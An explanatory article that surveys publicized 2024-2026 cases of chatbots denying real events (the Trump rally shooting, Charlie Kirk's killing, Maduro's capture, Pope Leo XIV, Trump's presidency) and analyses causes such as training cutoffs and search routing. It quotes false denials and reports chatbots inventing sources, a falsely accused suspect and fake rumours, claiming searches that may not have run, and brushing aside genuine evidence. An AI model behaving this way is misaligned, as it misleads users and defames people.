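# Chatbots that called real recent events fabricated: the publicized cases of 2024 to 2026, their causes and the fixes

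## What does it mean for a chatbot to deny a real event?

Between 2024 and 2026, several widely used chatbots told people that real, recent events had not happened. In a typical exchange from October 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote about Pope Francis as though he still led the Catholic Church. The user, an employee of the Catholic broadcaster EWTN, corrected it: "The current pope is Leo XIV." The reply began, "Pope Leo XIV does not exist." ChatGPT added that Francis was still pope "as of right now (October 2025)", with no death, resignation or conclave since his election in 2013, and that anyone who had mentioned a Leo XIV was joking, repeating a rumour or prophecy, or "genuinely misinformed". Francis had died earlier that year, and the cardinals had elected Leo on May 8. The exchange appears in the National Catholic Register's *Leo XIV Is the Pope. Apparently, No One Told AI*.

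A chatbot denies a real event when it says the event did not happen, or when it treats the evidence for the event as fake, satirical or hypothetical. Ordinary errors about the news are more common and less strange, and telling the two apart requires some idea of where a chatbot's answers come from.

### Four places an answer can come from

A chatbot can draw an answer about the news from its trained parameters, its system prompt, the conversation or a web search.

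The parameters are the billions of numbers that developers adjust while a language model trains on a very large body of text. They don't change after training. The training cutoff is the date after which the training text contains little or nothing, so a post-cutoff event, one that happened later, has almost no effect on the parameters. The cutoff is often many months before the release date because developers still have to train, tune and test the model after gathering the text. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, but its documentation page *GPT-5* gives the cutoff as September 30, 2024. Leo's election falls in the ten months between. The National Catholic Register's journalist mistakenly assured GPT-5's users that the model knows about Leo because it came out after the election. The model doesn't know about him unless something other than its parameters supplies the fact. The gap has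 since shortened to about four months for GPT-6 Astra, which has a cutoff of April 30, 2026 according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and was announced on September 3, 2026 according to the model directory LLM Reference.

A cutoff is also less exact than a single date suggests. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, gives two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on public text up to July 2025, but its knowledge is "most extensive and reliable" only up to January 2025. Leo's election fell between those dates, so the training text may mention it without covering it well. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states, and therefore treats the release date as the only firm upper limit on what the parameters can hold.

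Asking a model for its training cutoff does not help much either. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for every week, and looked for the point at which the answers suddenly got worse. For xAI's Grok 4, the drop came in late 2024, in line with the cutoff of November 2024 that xAI declares. When the researchers asked Grok 4 for its cutoff, it answered November 2023. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, two years before the drop that the test detected.

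A language model has no internal clock, so it can give today's date only if the text in front of it states the date. Otherwise, it gives whatever date its training makes likely. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford measured this in two ways in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They asked models for the current year, and they had models continue openings such as "In 2023 there". Continuing with "was" puts 2023 in the past, while "is" or "will" puts it in the present or future. They took a model's implied present to be the first year for which the present and future forms outweighed the past ones. In models tuned to follow instructions, the results of both methods were within a year of the end of the training data. A model that isn't told the date therefore behaves as if the present were around the time its training data ended.

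Developers get around this with the system prompt, standing instructions placed before the user's first message that users seldom see. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) examines the one Anthropic publishes for its apps. That prompt gives the current date near the top, and Willison remarks that nearly every provider does the same. OpenAI supplies the date even when programmers use its model without the ChatGPT app. When Willison asked GPT-5 for the date this way, it correctly answered August 15, 2025, though he had not supplied the date (*GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, 2025).

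A model given the date in its prompt can name the right year and still write as if it were earlier. The Stanford group put a target year in the system prompt of a small model that they had trained to use such a line. The model named that year in 94.6% of 351 trials, but shifted its verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Among the other models tested, most of them larger, the best shifted its tenses in 53.3% of trials and none of the rest reached 40%. Two that named the target year every time shifted their tenses in about 1% of trials or fewer. All the models were open-weight, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to ChatGPT. Still, the reply in the October exchange follows the same pattern, giving the right month and then describing the Church as it stood before the cutoff.

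System prompts often state the training cutoff too, and the date they give can be wrong. On OpenAI's developer forum, the user dmarkin reported in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06* that GPT-5.4 cited a built-in cutoff of June 2024 and declined to "state reliably" anything later. Another forum member reproduced the behaviour and noted that the documentation gives August 31, 2025. If both users are right, the model had fourteen months of knowledge that its system prompt implied it lacked.

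The model can also draw on the conversation, which includes the user's messages and any links, photographs or screenshots that come with them. In the October exchange, the conversation contained the right answer and the model overrode it. Developers let models do this because people do bring false beliefs to chatbots, and sometimes the most useful reply is a false-premise correction, which tells the user that the question rests on something untrue. The Claude prompt that Willison quotes includes a warning that a message "may contain a false statement or presupposition" and an instruction to think through a user's correction before accepting it, since users make mistakes too. But a real post-cutoff event and a hoax look alike if the model relies only on its parameters, because neither is in the training text. A user who reports a new pope gives the model much the same evidence as one who has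 fallen for a fake headline.

A web search can settle whether an event happened, if one is run. In search routing, the model or the product around it decides whether to search before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) describes ChatGPT as choosing whether to search based on the question. According to OpenAI's current help page, ChatGPT still "may search the web automatically", and users can also start a search manually. The leaked search instructions for Claude that Willison discusses reserve search for information past the model's knowledge cutoff, fast-changing topics and real-time data. In ambiguous cases, they tell the model to answer directly and offer to search.

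Before sending a question to search, the model or product has to detect that the stored answer may be out of date, and nothing in that answer shows when it stopped being true. The need to search is obvious for a football score, but perhaps not for the name of the pope, which had not changed since 2013. When the National Catholic Register's journalist explicitly told ChatGPT to look Leo up online, it found the election and withdrew its earlier answer.

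Many newer models also write a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Users often see only a summary of it. Claude 4 can run a search partway through its trace and then reason about the results. A saved trace can show whether a search ran and how the model treated the results, which a screenshot of the final answer usually cannot.

### Four answers to "Who is the pope?"

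Suppose that someone put this question to a chatbot in late 2025. The possible replies fall into four kinds.

- A correct answer names Leo XIV. For a model whose training cutoff lay before May 2025, that means the name came from a search, the system prompt or the user.
- A stale answer names Francis, as current fact, and disputes nothing that the user has written.
- A hedged answer names Francis as the last pope in the training data and adds that this may have changed.
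- A denial insists on Francis and rejects Leo: no conclave has taken place, or the user has misread something.

A conversation can begin with a stale answer and turn into a denial. In the October exchange, ChatGPT's first mention of Francis was merely stale, and the denial came only after the user supplied the true name. In other conversations, the chatbot accepts the correction. The National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Jokes in Spain* relays, second-hand, a story Leo told for a laugh in June 2026, in which he asked an AI system what the pope should say to the Spanish bishops. The answer opened with what Pope Francis would say. Leo objected that he thought there was another pope, and the system agreed at once, so its answer was stale but not a denial.

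Anthropic asked for the hedged answer in May 2025. It instructed Claude in its prompt that it "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about events after January 2025 and should let the user know that it cannot tell whether they are true. But a developer's instruction does not guarantee how a chatbot will respond. On October 31, 2025, the Register's journalist got a denial of Leo from Claude too, though he did not record which version he used or whether it could search.

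A training cutoff doesn't force a model to deny later events. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. When asked about events after their knowledge ran out, GPT-4o declined to answer 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 95% of the time, but gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% of the time. The test was easier than ordinary use because it invited the models to abstain and its questions assumed the event had happened, as in asking who had died outside a hotel on a given morning. A user who tells a chatbot about a new pope makes a claim that the model can reject, and seldom adds that it can say it doesn't know.

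Of the three failures, the hedged answer does the least damage. It is true, though unhelpful when the chatbot could have run a search. The other two are harder to rank. A stale answer may do more harm than a denial to people who do not know the facts, because they could act on it without suspecting that it is out of date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 about factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood. It based its guidance on older, laxer American limits and expressed no uncertainty, although the European Union had set a limit at exactly that level in February 2024.

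Denial is still worse than a stale answer because the model rejects the user's correction. A user who spots a stale answer can usually fix it in one message, but a user facing a denial has no obvious option except to order a search or give up. The model also invents support for its denial, since no true support exists. ChatGPT named the wrong pope, but it also claimed that no pope had died in twelve years and offered three explanations for the user's supposed error. The Irish Times' *My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me* (2026) describes the same behavior four months later, when ChatGPT offered to correct the writer "gently but clearly". The writer admits that she questioned her own memory for a second.

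### The publicized cases and their evidence

The cases below are denials of real events that users or the press publicized between 2024 and 2026, with the chatbots' words quoted. They concern shootings, election results, a new pope, a military raid and the current year. In an earlier case, from February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a user looking for a screening of the second *Avatar* film that it was not out yet (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*). The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, although it had given the date as February 12, 2023 earlier in the same conversation, and suggested that the user's phone was faulty. Microsoft responded that the preview "may make mistakes".

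Pringle sensibly wrote that users had "allegedly" had these conversations. Most of the evidence about denials consists of screenshots and journalists' own tests of the chatbots. A screenshot can leave out earlier messages, including one that asked the chatbot to play a role. Silicon Republic called the Bing conversations difficult to confirm but noted that many users and several news sites had received similar replies.

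The model version is often unknown, and the chatbot's answers about itself are weak evidence of it. ChatGPT told the Register's journalist that its built-in knowledge ended in June 2024, which he took as a sign that it was the older GPT-4. But Çıtak (2025) reported that a supposed leak of ChatGPT's system prompt for GPT-5 gives the same date. OpenAI has not confirmed the leak. If it is genuine, the date fits either model.

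Answers also vary between runs. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and the same question can trigger a web search one time and not the next. The National Catholic Register called correct answers about Pope Leo "hit or miss" across users. People are also more likely to share a startling error than a correct answer.

Several EWTN employees and an Irish columnist separately got false answers about the same pope, so doctored screenshots are an unlikely explanation. But no number of screenshots can establish how often a chatbot denies a real event, because they leave out the ordinary conversations that nobody saved.

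## Why did chatbots deny the Trump rally shooting, the killing of Charlie Kirk and the capture of Maduro?

The chatbots could not have learned in training about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 or the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. But not knowing about an event doesn't by itself make a chatbot deny it, and these products all had some way to get newer information. The problem differed from case to case. Meta had programmed its chatbot not to discuss the rally shooting. Grok and Perplexity's bot dismissed official statements about Kirk that users had shown them. ChatGPT most likely never ran a search when a journalist asked about Maduro.

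### Meta AI and the rally shooting

On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Trump during a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, people were posting screenshots in which Meta AI, the chatbot in Messenger and Meta's other apps, would not discuss the shooting. Cercone and Swann (2024) looked into the complaints for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In a screenshot posted on X on July 28, someone asked Meta AI to "tell me about the assassination attempt on Trump." The chatbot replied that it couldn't assist with that and added, "I don't always have access to the most up-to-date information." The same person then asked about Kamala Harris's presidential campaign and got a detailed answer, including her announcement of July 21. Meta AI could describe an event from eight days after the shooting, so outdated information can't have been the real reason for the refusal.

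In a second screenshot, someone asked Meta AI why it had "rich and structured information" about the Harris campaign but not about the assassination attempt on Trump. Meta AI answered that the attempt "is a fictional event" and that the campaign was real and ongoing.

On July 30, Joel Kaplan, Meta's vice president of global policy, confirmed in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* (2024) that Meta had deliberately kept its chatbot from answering questions about the shooting. He explained that the first reports of such an event come mixed with confusion and conspiracy theories, including claims that the shooting never took place. Meta did not want its chatbot to repeat them, so it programmed a generic reply that it couldn't provide any information. This was a topic block, a fix that makes the product return a fixed non-answer on one subject. Kaplan wrote that Meta had since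 updated the responses and "should have done this sooner". He said Meta AI had continued to give wrong answers "in a small number of cases", some of which asserted that the shooting hadn't happened. He called these answers hallucinations and described them as an industry-wide problem.

"Hallucination" usually means fluent but false output from a language model, so the word describes the denial without explaining it. Kaplan's post also gives two more specific reasons why chatbots get breaking news wrong. Their answers rest on training data from before the event, and many false claims spread after it. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because a model that finished training before July 13 could not have absorbed later rumours unless the product supplied it with fresh text, for example through a search. The answer about Harris suggests that Meta AI did get fresh text on some subjects. Kaplan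 doesn't say whether it got any on the shooting, or whether a search ran in the conversations that ended in a denial.

The order of events is unclear too. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* says that Meta AI first refused to answer and "eventually started" to deny the shooting. The second screenshot suggests that the two overlapped. Its user was complaining that Meta AI had nothing to say about the shooting, so the block presumably still applied to plain questions. A question about why the chatbot treated two subjects differently may not have triggered it. The model would then have had to explain a difference that Meta's engineers had created, probably with no information about the block and no record of the shooting. Calling one event real and the other fictional would have sounded plausible. This is a guess from one screenshot, but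 it would explain why the denial took the odd form of a comparison.

Three PolitiFact staff members asked Meta AI the same questions on July 29 and 30, and all three got a summary of what was then known about the shooting instead of a denial. Either Meta's update had already arrived or the denial had always been rare. One of the replies about Harris, however, wrongly said that she had not announced a run that year. Any fix Meta had made evidently didn't make the chatbot reliable about her campaign, which began a week after the shooting.

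Trump and his supporters saw political censorship. On July 30, Trump urged his followers to "go after Meta and Google", and his eldest son accused the technology companies of interfering in the election to help Harris. They were right that Meta had deliberately stopped its chatbot from answering questions about the shooting, a subject that mattered to Trump, while it answered freely about Harris. But Kaplan denied any bias, and the experts who spoke to Cercone and Swann did not believe that either company was favouring a candidate on purpose. One of them, Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, argued that deliberate filtering could bring a political backlash and damage the companies' businesses, though that incentive doesn't show what happened inside Meta.

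Google's part in the dispute makes Meta's explanation somewhat easier to believe. Google's search box had offered no autocomplete suggestions for the assassination attempt. The company said the feature had "built-in protections related to political violence" that were out of date. So a second company's precaution against mishandling political violence had hidden a real case of it, without anyone at Google having to decide after the shooting to hide it. PolitiFact's staff also repeated some of the searches that had drawn complaints. A search for Trump did bring up a box of headlines with Harris's name on it, but the results further down the page, which the videos on social media hadn't shown, were mostly about Trump.

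In the same period, Meta also wrongly labelled a genuine photograph of the shooting's aftermath, though no chatbot was involved. The widely shared photograph showed Trump with his fist in the air just after the shooting. Someone altered it so that the Secret Service agents around him seemed to be smiling. Fact-checkers rated the altered version, and Meta correctly put a warning label on it. Meta's software also labels images that are "the same or almost exactly the same" as one that fact-checkers have rated. The genuine photograph differed from the fake only in the agents' faces, so the software labelled it too. The similarity test was too coarse to tell the original from the forgery, a problem that has little in common with a language model calling a real shooting fictional. But someone who already suspected Meta would have seen the company mark a real picture of the event as false and its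 chatbot call the event itself fictional.

### Grok, Perplexity and the killing of Charlie Kirk

Kirk, a conservative activist who founded the student group Turning Point USA, was speaking at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025, when a gunman shot and killed him. Videos of the shooting appeared on X almost at once. Users there can tag Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and get a public reply under the post they are asking about. At the time, the AI search company Perplexity ran a similar bot account. The bots' denials of the killing are better documented than most because they appeared in public rather than in private chats, and several newsrooms quoted the same words.

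Engadget's *Grok claimed the Charlie Kirk assassination video was a 'meme edit'* reports that shortly after the videos began to spread, a user asked Grok whether Kirk could have survived. Grok answered that he "takes the roast in stride" and "survives this one easily". Another user objected that Kirk had been shot in the neck, and Grok called the clip "a meme video with edited effects". When a third user challenged this, Grok said the effects made Kirk look shot in mid-sentence for comedy, and that he was "fine and active as ever". Primetimer's *Did Grok claim Charlie Kirk death was a hoax?* reports that a user asked why the FBI would confirm the death if it wasn't true. Grok replied that there was "No FBI involvement or cover-up" and that the shot was fictional.

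Missing information could explain Grok's replies up to this point. It had no record of a shooting, and it interpreted a clip that seemed to show one in a way that left Kirk alive. But in another reply that Engadget describes, Grok wrote that several news outlets and President Trump had confirmed the death, and still used the word "meme" for what it took to be "satirical commentary on reactions to political violence". The model therefore had access to news of the death by then. Engadget doesn't reproduce the whole post, and "meme" may have referred to the particular post under discussion rather than the killing. If it did refer to the killing, Grok had the correct information but interpreted it to fit its earlier mistake.

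Grok also rejected official statements. Reuters' *Rumors, misinformation about Charlie Kirk killing rampant on social media* (2025) reports that Grok told users a screenshot of Turning Point USA's announcement appeared to be "fake". Primetimer quotes a longer reply, in which Grok wrote that searches of Trump's accounts and official sites "show no such post or statement". The two outlets may be describing different posts, since Turning Point's announcement would not have been on Trump's accounts. The longer reply doesn't show whether Grok searched and found nothing, perhaps because it looked too early or in the wrong place, or reported a search it never ran.

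CBS News found a dozen posts from the day after the killing in which Grok still wrote that Kirk was alive. Other replies called the FBI's offer of a reward a "hoax" or described the reports of his death as conflicting after officials had confirmed it. By that morning, Engadget had seen Grok acknowledge the death, though it still mentioned an "unrelated" meme video. Both accounts can be right because Grok writes each reply separately, and a correction in one thread does not carry over to the next. CBS News did not count Grok's correct answers, so the dozen posts don't show how often Grok was wrong.

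Perplexity's bot made much the same mistakes in a more formal tone. Under a video of someone condemning the killing, it wrote that the speaker was discussing a "hypothetical scenario" and that Kirk was "still alive". It also called a White House graphic about the death "fabricated", citing a lack of official confirmation, although the graphic was itself official confirmation. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI 'Fact Checks' Spread False Claims* (2025) includes another post, from September 11, in which the bot told a user that the original tweet "contains some misinformation, as Charlie Kirk is still alive."

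A Perplexity spokesperson told Reuters and CBS News that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate". Another told CBS News that the bot on X lacked improvements the company had made to its technology, and Perplexity then took the bot off X. That explanation was vague, but it was the only technical one that either Perplexity or xAI offered. An outdated bot might have had an older model, a weaker search tool or a poorer rule for when to search. xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters, and X did not respond to CBS News.

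xAI offered no explanation, but S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre for responsible AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that these systems produce likely text rather than checked facts, and that a chatbot might pick up doubts about the death if enough people were expressing them. Many people were, and according to NewsGuard, conspiracy-minded accounts claimed that AI had generated the video of the shooting. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering. Grok's access to posts on X may have brought such doubts into its answers. This explains the later replies better than the first ones, which came when the videos had only just begun to spread. For those, a simpler explanation is that Grok's training data showed Kirk as a living man who argued with people on stage, and Grok described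 the clip to match, saying he was "debating".

Caution about breaking news does not alone explain why Grok denied Kirk's death. While denying it, Grok also told users that the alleged gunman was Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah, "Based on verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News". None of those outlets had reported this. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto who told reporters he was "shocked" by the thousands of posts naming him, according to The Star's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (2025). Grok claimed to have checked in both cases, but a fixed standard of evidence, however strict, would not have led it to reject a death that major news organisations had confirmed and accept an accusation that none of them had made.

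ChatGPT also denied the killing, though in a private chat and for only one message. Ruthie Blum, a columnist at the Jewish News Syndicate, describes the exchange in *Beware of feel-good fake and AI bloopers*. She asked ChatGPT for four false stories that had spread after Kirk's murder and that fact-checkers had debunked, and it supplied them within two seconds. She didn't recognise any of them and asked whether they were real. ChatGPT replied that it had made them up as illustrations, because Kirk "has not, in fact, been assassinated" and there were no real rumours to list. When Blum gave it the date of the killing, ChatGPT thanked her, apologised and wrote that major outlets had "widely reported" the death.

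ChatGPT's quick reversal doesn't show that it checked the facts. Blum's correction may have prompted a search, as it should have, but she doesn't mention one. Without a search, ChatGPT had no basis for its remark about major outlets and was simply agreeing with her, as it might have agreed with someone who was wrong. Her first question had also stated the murder as a fact, and ChatGPT answered it without objecting. It denied the murder only when she asked whether the examples were genuine, and the denial served as its excuse for having invented them.

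### The capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug-trafficking charges. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked chatbots about it. ChatGPT began its reply with "That didn't happen" and said that the United States had not invaded Venezuela and that Maduro had not been captured. Perplexity answered that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting or official records". Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the mistake in the same test, according to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models whom Barrett interviewed. Marcus published *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* the same day.

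Both chatbots also suggested how the user might have been misled. ChatGPT said people could be confused by "sensational headlines", by "social media misinformation" or by mistaking sanctions, criminal charges and rhetoric for military action. Perplexity said any sensational claims Barrett had seen probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Neither explanation was absurd, since fake pictures of Maduro under armed guard did circulate after the raid. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* traced some of them to Google's image tools with a watermark detector. But the capture was real, and a chatbot's warning about misinformation could have led users to doubt that it had happened.

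Perplexity's answer described Maduro as still president "as of late 2025". It also included the claim that no invasion had captured him, which had no date and was false when Barrett read it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) calls the answer "technically accurate" because of the 2025 date, which is generous.

Journalists disagreed about the cause, and so about who was at fault. Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for products with a training cutoff. The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a cutoff in September 2024, fifteen months before the raid. Marcus similarly argued that a pure language model is "inevitably stuck in the past" and that everything else in the product sits on top of it, "with more or less reliability".

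The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, the Columbia University research group that wrote the Columbia Journalism Review article, instead blamed search routing, the automatic choice of whether to search the web. When its staff put Wired's question to ChatGPT on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff can't have determined the answer. On the day of the raid, the routing had apparently left a question about Maduro to the model's stored knowledge. Companies automate this choice because searches cost money and slow down replies, and they do not disclose how the routing systems work.

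The retest shows that ChatGPT could answer this question with the model it had, but inconsistent routing may not fully explain the earlier failure, because two days of heavy coverage had passed and OpenAI may have changed something in the meantime. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test and concluded that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". He believes AI companies employ large numbers of people to correct such errors one at a time without announcing it. His only evidence of a patch is the better answer, though, and answers vary between runs. Telling a patch from chance would have required asking the same question many times in the same hour, and then again later in the day.

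The two chatbots that answered Barrett's question correctly are better evidence against the "expected behavior" view. Their models also have training cutoffs, and they were asked the same question on the same morning. A cutoff makes a search necessary, and the company is responsible for whether its product runs one. OpenAI and Perplexity both advertise web search, and Perplexity also promises content "in real time". Given those promises, Columbia Journalism Review is right to call the failure a product defect.

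Perplexity's reply to Wired also pointed to routing. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said Barrett's question had been flagged as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that something in the wording or context had led the product to spend less computing power on the question, which could leave the answer dependent on old data. Dwyer's remark doesn't make clear whether the question itself or something about the account set off the flag. Fewer resources might explain why Perplexity had nothing newer than late 2025, but not why it told Barrett that his premise was wrong instead of just saying it lacked newer information.

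Other tests found that chatbots did not usually deny such events. A journalist at Republic World (2026), an Indian news outlet, put one set of questions about Maduro's capture to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok, and most of them answered accurately. Two months later, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026) reported a test about the death of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. ChatGPT and Gemini both accepted that the death had been reported but got details wrong. ChatGPT named successor councils and described public reactions that were not in any verified search result, and Gemini gave the wrong time for the strike. The prompt made a denial less likely, since it gave the date, March 2, 2026, and asked which sources were confirming the death.

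### An argument in April

In late April 2026, almost four months after American forces captured Maduro, ChatGPT again denied the capture, this time at great length. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the personal blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces the conversation, including the writer's messages and the news reports the writer pasted in. That makes it more useful than a screenshot, although the post doesn't give the model version or say whether search was on. In the published text, ChatGPT's English sentences also contain stray words in Hindi, Arabic, Armenian and several other languages. The writer doesn't comment on them, and they may come from the model or from the way the text reached the blog.

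The writer had mentioned the capture in passing. ChatGPT replied that Maduro was still in power and that his arrest "simply isn't part of the verifiable record". It said the seizure of a head of state would "dominate every front page", break diplomatic relations and prompt emergency sessions at the United Nations, and that none of this had happened.

This argument is worthless from a model that has run no search if the capture came after its training cutoff, as it almost certainly did. It would be a good argument from a person who had been reading the front pages. ChatGPT wrote that this was not "a subtle 'maybe the training data missed it' situation", because so big an event would have left a trail everywhere. That reasoning is wrong because a big event is harder to miss only in text written after it happened.

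Criticism did not change ChatGPT's answer. When the writer passed on Claude's criticism that it was too confident, ChatGPT agreed and drafted the reply it should have given, which was that it was "not aware of that event" and that a recent claim would need checking. In the same message, it repeated that there was "no credible evidence" of an arrest.

The writer then produced evidence, and ChatGPT found a reason to reject each piece:

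- A list of outlets and institutions that had reported the capture, among them CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress, might be the work of a search tool that had stitched together a false consensus. ChatGPT asked for an actual article.
- A BBC report from January 6 was "a fabricated or corrupted article". ChatGPT pointed to missing spaces in the byline and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in the text, which are ordinary traces of copying from a web page.
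- An Associated Press report from April looked more authentic, and ChatGPT found this "more revealing".
- A passage from Trump's State of the Union address of February 24 was a "pastiche" of his speaking style.

ChatGPT's reply about the Associated Press report shows best how little these reasons had to do with the text. Its first objection was that the article contradicted itself. Its fourth was that the story was "almost too coherent", since real events leave contradictions unresolved. No report of the capture could have passed both tests, because an article with loose ends would fail the first and an article without them would fail the fourth. ChatGPT had assumed from the start that the event was false and was producing reasons why the articles looked real, not testing whether they were genuine.

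When the writer pasted in Trump's entire speech, ChatGPT replied that the speech contained too many enormous claims to be authentic. It listed several that would each be "epoch-defining", including the murder of Charlie Kirk. Kirk had been killed seven months earlier, but ChatGPT had no information about his death and treated the mention of it as evidence that the speech was fake.

ChatGPT partly dropped its denial later that day. The writer brought up a news story about an American soldier who had made around $400,000 by betting on the raid in advance. ChatGPT thought that the betting was probably real but found it suspicious that the news reports treated the capture as background, although that was normal by late April. It then offered to check the capture against "reliable, primary reporting", and the writer agreed. ChatGPT replied that the capture held up "in a limited, qualified sense"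 and that Maduro was in American custody after some form of operation. It said that it had based this on "the material in this conversation", so it seems that it still hadn't run a search. If so, it accepted the capture based on much the same material that it had been calling fabricated all day.

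## Why did chatbots reject a new president, a new pope and a new prime minister?

In March 2026, ChatGPT told a user that Sanae Takaichi was not the prime minister of Japan, although she had held the job for five months. This kind of error is harder to excuse than a mistake about a shooting or a raid in its first few hours, when reports are thin and confused. Evidence of a change of office grows every week.

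A model given today's date can infer from the four-year election cycle that a US presidential term has ended, though not who won. The date is less help with a pope, who serves until he dies or resigns, or with a Japanese prime minister, whose party can choose a new leader at almost any time. Chatbots got all three offices wrong, so a predictable election date evidently didn't prevent the error.

### Joe Biden's second term

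On January 23, 2025, three days after Donald Trump's inauguration, Meta AI told Reuters that "the current president of the United States is Joe Biden". It added that, according to the most recent information, Trump had taken office on January 20. A person familiar with the matter said that Meta gave the problem urgent status, according to Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025). Meta AI gave an outdated answer even though it had the new information, but it didn't deny that Trump had taken office.

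In *Why ChatGPT 4o trying to convince me wrong facts?*, a May 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-4o insisted for several messages that Biden was president and that the election would take place in November 2025. It changed its answer only when the user told it to check the internet. The user posted no transcript, but if the account is accurate, GPT-4o had gone from giving an outdated answer to denying the correct one.

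Another forum member replied that this was normal because the model's information ended in June 2024. The user objected that by May 2025 it should have known the election was over. The objection was fair because an American presidential election can't fall in November 2025. GPT-4o seems to have moved the election to keep it in the future instead of concluding that the date had passed.

In August 2025, the technology news site The Register tested gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of two open-weight models that OpenAI had just released, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Briefly's *OpenAI's open LLMs can't believe that Trump is president* summarises the test. The model answered that Biden had won the 2024 election, "securing a second term in office", and "remains the sitting president as of August 2025". It cited official vote counts and the Electoral College results. In other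 attempts, it refused to answer, warned that the election came after its knowledge cutoff or named a winner who doesn't exist.

The model invented Biden's win rather than repeating old information, since he never won that election. OpenAI gives the gpt-oss models a training cutoff of June 2024, when Biden was president and had enough delegates to secure the Democratic nomination. He didn't withdraw until July 21, so the training data would have pointed to a contest between Biden and Trump. Even ChatGPT, which had access to information newer than its training data, still described him as a candidate an hour after the news of his withdrawal broke, according to Futurism.

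A model can't tell the date by itself, so the phrase "as of August 2025" suggests that gpt-oss-20b's input included the date. The model could infer from it that the election was over, and it then supplied a winner. Its training text would have contained many articles correctly stating that official counts and the Electoral College had confirmed Biden's 2020 victory over Trump. The model may have moved those details forward by four years. This is a guess, but it would explain why the model gave such specific support for a made-up result.

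The training text of a model in this position can even make a true correction look false. If a user objects that Biden wasn't on the ballot, the text suggests that he was, because he had been campaigning for more than a year when it ended.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both models as able to use tools such as web search, but whoever runs a downloaded copy has to connect the tool. Without it, the model has only its parameters and the text the user gives it. It also lacks a commercial chatbot's system prompt, which a developer can use to supply missing news. Anthropic did this when it told Claude who had won the 2024 election. OpenAI can update ChatGPT quickly, but it can't update copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded.

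The Register couldn't reproduce the error in the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, and concluded that the problem seemed specific to the smaller one. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters to the smaller one's 20.9 billion, but both have the same training cutoff, so the larger one had no more information about the result. At best, it was better at detecting that it lacked the information, and even that is doubtful as a general rule, because gpt-oss-120b seldom indicated this in the test by Pęzik and colleagues. A commenter on *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a LessWrong review, tried both versions and found their lack of world knowledge "very noticeable". The Register's result is good evidence that the smaller model could invent an election result, but much weaker evidence that the larger one couldn't.

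### Pope Leo, from confusion to refusal

Pope Leo XIV had led the Catholic Church for almost six months when the National Catholic Register collected its examples. In the mildest denial, on October 31, 2025, ChatGPT told the paper's journalist that there "might be a bit of confusion with the name", as there had never been a Pope Leo XIV, though there had been several other popes named Leo.

The answer was polite, but its "never" covered the whole history of the papacy up to the day of the question, while ChatGPT's stored information, by its own later account, stopped in June 2024. It could truthfully have said that it had no record of a Leo XIV. The EWTN employee who had offered Leo's name as a correction was told more bluntly that Leo "does not exist".

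Another EWTN employee told ChatGPT that people were saying it had claimed Francis wasn't dead. ChatGPT replied that Francis was alive but had resigned earlier in the year because of his health. It correctly gave Leo's papal name, his original name, Robert Francis Prevost, and the date of his election, May 8. It added that Francis was living quietly in the Mater Ecclesiae Monastery and sometimes appeared at Vatican ceremonies.

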